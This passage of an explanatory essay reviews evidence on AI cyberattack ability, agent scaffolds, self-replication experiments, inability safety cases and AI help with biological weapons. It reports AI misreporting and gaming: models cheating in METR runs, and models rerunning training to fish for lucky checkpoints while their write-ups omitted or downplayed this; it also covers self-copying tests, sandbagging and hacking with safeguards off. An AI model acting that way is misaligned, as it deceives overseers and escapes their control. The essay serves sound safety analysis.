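Unlimited patience is a good test because it makes a defender consider how well a control would work if the attacker never got bored. But an AI system has other advantages over a human intruder, including speed. Expiring tokens stop an attacker who waits, but a token that lasts an hour is little protection against a program that steals it and finishes the job in ten minutes, so token lifetimes have to shrink as attackers speed up. This makes expiring tokens a less permanent barrier than a missing network path, though Anthropic puts both in the same group.

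Rate limits are also more useful than their place in the list suggests. Anthropic's own limit on outgoing data is consistent with its advice if somebody is watching, because a limit that keeps an intruder busy for weeks gives staff that long to notice the intrusion. If nobody is watching, a limit on password guesses only postpones the break-in. The value of friction therefore depends partly on how defenders use the delay.

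Hard barriers can fail too, because people build them out of software, and software contains mistakes. One technique that Carlini and colleagues call a hard barrier shuffles where an operating system keeps its code and data in memory, so that an attacker who can alter the memory does not know what to alter. The barrier resisted patient guessing, but they report that Mythos Preview got past it on Linux by finding another vulnerability that revealed the layout. This is the indirect strategy that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

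Mythos Preview found many vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including a number that an attacker could have triggered from another computer. The most encouraging result for defenders is that the model had not turned any of these into a working remote attack after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed.

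The model did much better when it started with an ordinary user's account and tried to gain full control of the machine. It built nearly a dozen working exploits of this kind, each combining up to four vulnerabilities. In a separate trial, the researchers gave it 100 known memory flaws in the kernel. It picked out 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded.

Layered defences stopped every remote attempt in April by a system that does not tire, a better result than Anthropic's general lesson would suggest. The report does not separate the effects of the layers, so either one hard barrier or a lot of combined friction could have stopped the attempts. If it was mostly friction, the result may not last. Opus 4.6's attempts on Firefox also nearly all failed, but that changed with the next model.

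### Tests on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. Real attacks string many such steps together, so AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

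AISI warned that its test networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defensive software and no staff to respond, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The self-copying experiments had much the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* nevertheless reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The article quoted AISI's wording further down, but someone who read only the opening would not have learned that this was untested.

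In April, Mythos Preview failed on another AISI network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. By June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI had reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the network in all 23 runs they completed between them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly older model, never solved it.

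The test also gives a figure for C, the cost that Saltzer and Schroeder thought hard to estimate. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker should expect to pay c/p for each success. When p is small, the price of the successful attempt greatly understates this figure. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD during a run that cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The run was one of a thousand, which together cost nearly $20,000 and also found several dozen lesser problems. On Zero Energy, p was close to 1, so the expected cost is about the price of a single run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the median as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

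Very few attackers have less than $168 to spend. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the figure leaves out the difficulty of getting past them. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models of similar ability during 2027.

Zero Energy still had nobody defending it. It is smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and thought such attacks would probably be detectable. AISI's April caveat is now narrower, because strong controls with no planted flaw did not keep these models out, but it is still unknown whether an alert security team would have caught them.

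### The charge of hype

Some security specialists suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and David Lie explained their doubts in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in Schneier on Security in April. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only its successes. Contractors had given flaws exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, but Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. If it raised thousands, skilled people would still have to sort through them, and much of the old friction would remain.

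They also found it unclear how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. The security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's explanation was partly that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly that some benchmarks were so easy that both models scored near the top.

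Epoch AI mostly shared the sceptics' doubts about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier AI tools had. However, curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said that false alarms were few overall. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploiting flaws, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

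The sceptics have a good case about how new the advance was, but it gives little support to an argument from friction. If cheap public models could already find these flaws, then the labour of finding them had stopped being much of an obstacle before April. Turning a flaw into an attack still took labour, and the evidence for a jump is strongest at that step. The point about false alarms would have helped more if the rate had turned out to be high. Schneier and Lie were probably right, though, that the model would do worse on software unlike its training material, such as medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker would still have to supply expertise for those systems.

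### Attacks on real organisations

For most of 2026 the evidence came from laboratories. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He said the reason was that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, not that AI had invented new attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) cites as evidence a surge in the number of flaws companies were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

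Three weeks later the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements do not quite conflict, because the earlier one concerned exploitation of the many newly discovered flaws, while the later one concerned attacks using old weaknesses. But anyone who took the quiet of early November as a sign that the laboratory results did not matter in practice would have been wrong about the preceding two months.

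The details in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, fit the idea that the defence that had failed was friction. Attackers were combining ready-made agent scaffolds, designed for testing a company's own defences, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The tools made their attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive, but gave them no technique that a typical attacker lacked. A forgotten password or key, protected only by the tedium of looking for it, might once have sat unnoticed for years but could now turn up in minutes.

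The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports those who defend ordinary precautions against the view that AI has made established defences useless. It is weaker evidence about the hard barriers, since these attackers seem to have been looking for the easiest targets and many were using cheap models, much less capable than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The NCSC's statement also describes what organisations could do, and the rise happened because many had not done it.

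For now, the new tools try so many things that defenders who keep watch can easily detect them. The NCSC added that this may change if someone builds the next tools for stealth.

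## Missing tools and what tests of today's systems can show

The attackers in the NCSC's November report used ready-made scaffolds that let existing models act, so they did not need to train their own. A few years earlier, people often dismissed such worries because a language model only produced text and could not open a web page, run a program or remember yesterday's conversation. This was true of the products on sale, but it would stay true only if nobody added the missing parts, and adding them costs very little compared with training a model.

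### What tools add

Language models in 2022 usually gave plausible but wrong answers when asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers. If the scaffold around the same model can run code, the model writes a one-line program, and the scaffold runs it and puts the correct answer into the model's next input. For browsing, the model writes a page's address and the scaffold fetches the text. Memory can be as simple as a file of notes that the scaffold saves and feeds back later. For computer control, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot and carries out the clicks and keystrokes that the model writes in reply.

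None of this requires changing the model's weights. The most important addition is probably feedback on the results of the model's actions. An agent can make a mistake, read the error message and try something else, while a model that gives a single answer has to be right the first time.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such additions help. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the tool raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would.

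Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned (trained a little further) to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The table gives this estimate and some of the others.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
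|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser for answering questions (WebGPT) | Over 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold for programming (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. An improvement that costs 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, which many people who could never train a leading model can afford.

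The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and had little confidence in any single number. They also left out the cost of skilled labour. Each gain applies only to certain tests, while extra training tends to help with nearly everything. Some additions are cheap to build but expensive to run, which creates new friction for anyone who wants to use them on a large scale.

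### From chatbots to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only exchange text with a user. In March 2023 the company announced plugins that let it browse the web and run code. That spring, hobbyists built AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop where it set its own tasks and usually got stuck. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer using screenshots. By the end of 2025, agents that write and test software were ordinary products. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, in 2026 after a fairly vague instruction.

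Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this process "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He argued that the models of the time were hobbled because they had to answer at once, could not use a computer and forgot each conversation when it ended, and that removing these limits would release ability they already had. He counted unhobbling as a source of progress alongside larger training runs and better algorithms, and expected it to turn chatbots into something like remote workers by about 2027.

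He was largely right about the direction, but tools were only part of what changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is more than a thousandfold increase. METR lets models use tools in these tests, so most of the increase must have come from models getting better at using them. Someone who said in 2023 that AutoGPT would not get far had a good point about GPT-4, but would have been wrong to assume that the next models would do as badly.

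### How much the scaffold matters now

Elicitation is what testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. Choosing a scaffold is a large part of it, and researchers have measured how much the choice matters.

The choice of scaffold mattered a lot for models from 2024 and 2025. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a standard set of software repairs with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap for the same model, 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when it moved from a public scaffold to its developer's own. Having fewer tools can sometimes help, though. In another of that paper's examples, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success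 rate from 80% to 100%.

The gap seems to have narrowed for newer models, at least in programming. The survey's figures for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that spread comes from comparing two versions of the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three recent open models, each with three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the choice of task. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. These figures compare working scaffolds, so they don't measure how much worse a model performs without any tools.

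The evidence is less settled outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a controlled comparison on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. Some reported gaps are partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison used only 15 tasks, and chance alone could move a score by about half as much.

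A tester who reports the average score from a single scaffold may also miss a dangerous ability, even if the average is accurate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A person with a harmful aim needs to succeed at one particular task and can try several scaffolds until one works.

### The Fudan study

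The self-copying test that Pan, Dai and colleagues ran at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2024 illustrates how much a result can depend on the test. By then OpenAI and Google had tested o1 and Gemini 1.0 on tasks related to self-replication and, according to Pan and colleagues, reported the lowest level of risk. The Fudan group used two open models that ranked below those models on public leaderboards, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. It told each model to make a running copy of itself on the same device, then did not intervene. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

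The simple scaffold let the model run commands, read messages from programs running in the background, and declare that it had finished. At each step it also made the model write down what it understood, what it still did not know, what it had found out, and its next three moves. Pan and colleagues describe this scaffold as a slight improvement on the developers' scaffolds.

In one trial, the model needed to check whether a network port was free and tried three standard programs, none of which the researchers had installed. It then wrote its own in Python, which took about seven attempts to get right. Another trial ended when the model responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down the one that was running it.

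Pan and colleagues did not run o1 with their scaffold or their own models with OpenAI's, and the tasks were different. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from the scaffold and how much from an easier task. The folder the models started in already held the weights and a script for launching them, and the main trials involved no break-in and no second machine. The result does show that a developer's low rating for a strong model gave little idea of what weaker models could do in a slightly different test.

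In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, the smallest of which had 14 billion parameters. They criticized the developers for not describing their scaffolds in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and published their own.

The main objection was that copying files is not the dangerous part, since computer viruses have done it for decades. METR's standard for autonomous replication also required a model to earn money and spend it on more computing power. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that others had proposed such a standard, and left it for future work. Black, Stickland and colleagues, at AISI, divided the problem into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware, and staying there.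 The first Fudan study mainly tested an easy form of the third. On AISI's 86 tasks, five leading models succeeded at many components. They were improving rapidly but did not yet pose a credible threat.

The objection is right about what the study left out. But the reassurance now depends on different obstacles, so the persistence premise has to hold for earning money and getting hardware. Palisade's experiments in 2026 had already added the break-in.

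### Inability safety cases

Developers rely on results like these when they decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause such harm even without restraints. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses one to illustrate what an early case might look like.

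Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the steps. In slightly simplified form, the developer has to show that:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed ways in which people or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a system would have to manage before it could carry out those plans.
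3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on examples of how to do them.
4. The fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there.
5. The system will go on failing for the whole deployment window, the period for which the developer wants to run it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as its real opponents.

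This is an argument from present friction with the missing persistence premise added as step 5, along with a date. Steps 1 and 6 require a search for other routes to the harm and some check on how good that search was.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to hacking. One of its sample claims is that a model cannot raise a person with no technical skill to the level of a computer security apprentice. The proxy tasks are puzzles in finding and exploiting software flaws, and the pass mark is based on how people at each level perform.

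Much of their template concerns elicitation, because a model's failure on a test shows little if the testers did not try hard to make it succeed. For the most capable attackers, they ask testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Testers also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, though in 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of it. However hard the testers work, other people may keep a better scaffold secret, a government may have training data that the testers lack, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model will fail.

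An inability case lapses when one of its steps stops being true. The deployment window may end. Someone may publish a better scaffold, so the system in use is no longer the one that failed the tests. Monitoring may reveal a new kind of attack that the proxy tasks did not cover. Goemans and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to watching for such changes, revising the case and, in an emergency, taking the model offline. They admit that harm could occur before a developer notices it, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model, so a case for an open model has to account for changes much further into the future.

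Clymer and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety, so that the system fails even much easier versions of the task. Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Their estimates suggest how large the buffer might need to be. Suppose a model would need ten times its training compute to pass the proxy tasks. A new scaffold that improved performance on those tasks as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would use up the whole margin without any retraining. A hundredfold margin would be enough for that scaffold, but not for a second equally good one if the gains multiplied, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how much improvement a combination would bring.

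### How developers use inability arguments

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and move on to other arguments as models improved. Anthropic reached that point in one area in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had been able to rule out that any earlier model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could give that much help. It tightened security around the weights and added filters to block dangerous requests and answers. The safety argument then rested on those safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues would call control.

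Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as an inability case requires. If tests don't find the capability, that supports releasing the model only if they would probably have detected it in a model that had it.

In other areas, developers still rely on the argument that their models aren't capable enough to be dangerous. FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating AI research as not reached. OpenAI has a comparable "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and concluded that it did not reach this threshold. METR had unusually good access, including a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, but OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

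The measurement behind that conclusion was poor and depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. R&D World reports that when METR excluded those runs, it estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of its figures as robust. An inability case needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and an interval that wide hardly provides one, so the conclusion had to rest on METR's wider judgement of the model. The problem extends beyond this model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

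### When tools and money are not enough

If a model fails a test that withholds tools, the cause could be the missing tools or a lack of ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment by Epoch AI that supplied the tools. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

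Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5's notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

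GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not fully match the paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure in two case studies. Agents had six days and a large computing budget to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

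Other evidence from the same month is more favourable to the models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested only the choice and interpretation of experiments. The model received a research problem, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments it designed. Over eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Leading models had doubled their compute efficiency every three months since December 2025, although their final scores were not improving any faster than before.

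The two results are compatible. Sherburn gave the model a problem and a fixed agent to do the coding, while Epoch AI asked for the whole project and did not test Opus 5.5. A sceptic can fairly say that the Epoch AI result is better evidence than any complaint about missing tools, because the models had what they needed to run experiments and still fell well short. But the result comes from one task, and different elicitation might have produced more. Owen and Bye themselves wrote that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier, and they plan to expand and repeat the test. They will need new tasks, because the test cannot show whether a model could have invented the human method if the model has already read about it.

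## Laboratory skill as an obstacle to biological weapons

Scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that people can have the tools they need and still fail, as the models did in Epoch AI's October experiment. Anyone can read the published papers on a dangerous microbe, but they argue that working with living material takes skills that people don't learn from reading them, so better written advice, from an AI model or anyone else, will not get a beginner very far. This argument from present friction has more scholarship behind it than most, and it includes an explanation of why the obstacle should last.

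### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. In a biology laboratory it includes keeping stray microbes out of a sample and telling by eye whether cells are healthy. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working one.

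Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons design in 1995. In a summary for The Independent, they described how Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that was to design the atomic bomb, because the job would be too easy. The physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, which Bohr had wrongly thought would be impractical. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that weapons design depends partly on judgement that designers pass on in person, and that the ability could fade if a generation retired without teaching the next.

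Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some laboratory know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and an AI model that has read enough troubleshooting advice might supply it. Other know-how is manual and visual skill, which a person has to practise to acquire. Much of the dispute about AI and biology is over how much of the work depends on each kind.

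### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest case that tacit knowledge holds back biological weapons in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article she later expanded into a book. Living organisms vary and react to small changes in handling, so working with them depends heavily on experience. A weapon also needs several kinds of specialist, so the skill is spread across a team that has to stay together and share what it learns. Secrecy makes this harder, since people in a hidden programme can't freely consult outsiders or even nearby colleagues. On this view, a group can have money, equipment and every relevant document and still fail because of how it is organised.

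The Soviet biological weapons programme had nearly everything a terrorist group lacks. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, this secrecy kept its institutes from learning from one another. When the government set up a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures from older sites but still needed experienced people from those sites and years of adjustment. The lack of tacit knowledge slowed the programme, but the Soviet state overcame it with time and labour and did produce weapons. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people.

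The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo never acquired the laboratory skill to make effective biological weapons. Philipp Bleek, in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls its 1990s biological weapons programme the most extensive by any non-state group found up to then. The cult was rich and had members with scientific training, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that it faced the same constraints as the large state programmes. The cult's leader rewarded loyalty over competence, and secrecy cut the scientists off from anyone who could have corrected them.

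Aum is a less clear example than it first appears. The anthrax that the cult sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain, harmless to people, which looks more like a failure of information or supply than of manual skill. The cult also got around the obstacle by turning to sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Someone who correctly predicted that the cult's biologists would fail would still have been wrong to conclude that the cult was harmless.

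A *Book review* of *Barriers to Bioweapons* accepts that all five programmes it covers (American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum's) yielded little. The record is consistent but short. Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt comparable to Aum's, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher with long experience of anthrax at an Army laboratory. This fits the claim that skill matters, but the sender already had the skill and needed no organisation.

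### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In early 2024 the usual reassurance about AI and biology was that models added nothing to what the internet already offered. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached that conclusion about the public models of the time, and added that information alone is not enough to cause harm, because somebody must also make and release a physical agent. It quoted a similar statement from a US government commission, which began with the qualifier "At this time". *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, challenged the premise that such obstacles will persist. It argued that nobody knows how long the bottlenecks in equipment and materials will last, given progress in laboratory automation and the growing number of firms that do experiments for hire.

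In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged the tacit-knowledge argument itself. They argued that developers' safety assessments were falsely reassuring because they relied on the assumption that making a weapon requires skills nobody can put into words. They offered three kinds of evidence. A Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal training carried out complex chemical work to build the explosive he used in 2011. Scientists have documented in text how to construct viruses. And in long dialogues, three models from 2024 gave what Brent and McKelvey judged to be accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to develop biological weapons.

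The Norwegian case is the weakest of the three because making explosives is chemistry, and Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded at it. He was also interested in anthrax. Bleek's article is about the man's manifesto, which discussed anthrax, and reports no evidence that he ever obtained the bacterium or the ability to produce and spread it. Nobody knows how hard he tried, but the comparison does not show that biology is as easy to learn alone as chemistry.

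The dialogues are better evidence. They suggest that a good deal of know-how is merely unwritten, or is written where a beginner would not find it, and that models can supply it. But the people asking the questions and checking the answers knew the subject, and nobody without training tried the answers in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey therefore showed only that a model can give correct instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on whether a novice can get those instructions out of a model, recognise the wrong ones and carry out the rest.

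Brent and McKelvey also seem right to complain that most assessments measure how far a model could raise a beginner's abilities and neglect what it could do for someone already skilled. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, they wanted better tests for both groups, though they thought it might already be too late for such tests to help much. The 2001 letters show why the second group matters, as does a 2026 report from Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the report described several cases of scientific researchers misusing the company's models for this purpose.

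### The Virology Capabilities Test

If know-how could be written down but hasn't been, a written test can measure whether models have it. A team from SecureBio (a non-profit), UFABC (a university in Brazil), the MIT Media Lab and the Center for AI Safety built and published such a test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. It asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the kind a virologist would normally ask a more experienced colleague, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Many questions come with photographs or other images, and 172 of the 279 questions in the version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes need them.

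eWeek reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the virology test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model. The top score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled over that period.

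The models answered written questions, and no one did any laboratory work. The press overstated the result. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow reported in TIME that models now beat PhD-level virologists at solving problems in wet laboratories, where scientists handle biological material. The result still weakens a simple version of the friction argument, because practical advice that used to require knowing the right person was available from a commercial chatbot by spring 2025, at least where the developer's safeguards did not block the question.

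### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI models helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included Claude Opus 4, whose release had led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards the month before the study.

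The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols or teacher, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. A fifth task was to measure RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

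The main measure, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). There was no significant difference on any single task either. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 79.7% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without.

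This trial is the best public evidence on the question, but so few people finished that the results are compatible with very different answers. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting AI to roughly double the success rate, an effect within that interval. They calculated that, with completion this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

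Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had reached the step. Both analyses are exploratory, but they suggest a modest benefit that mostly disappeared before the end of the procedure.

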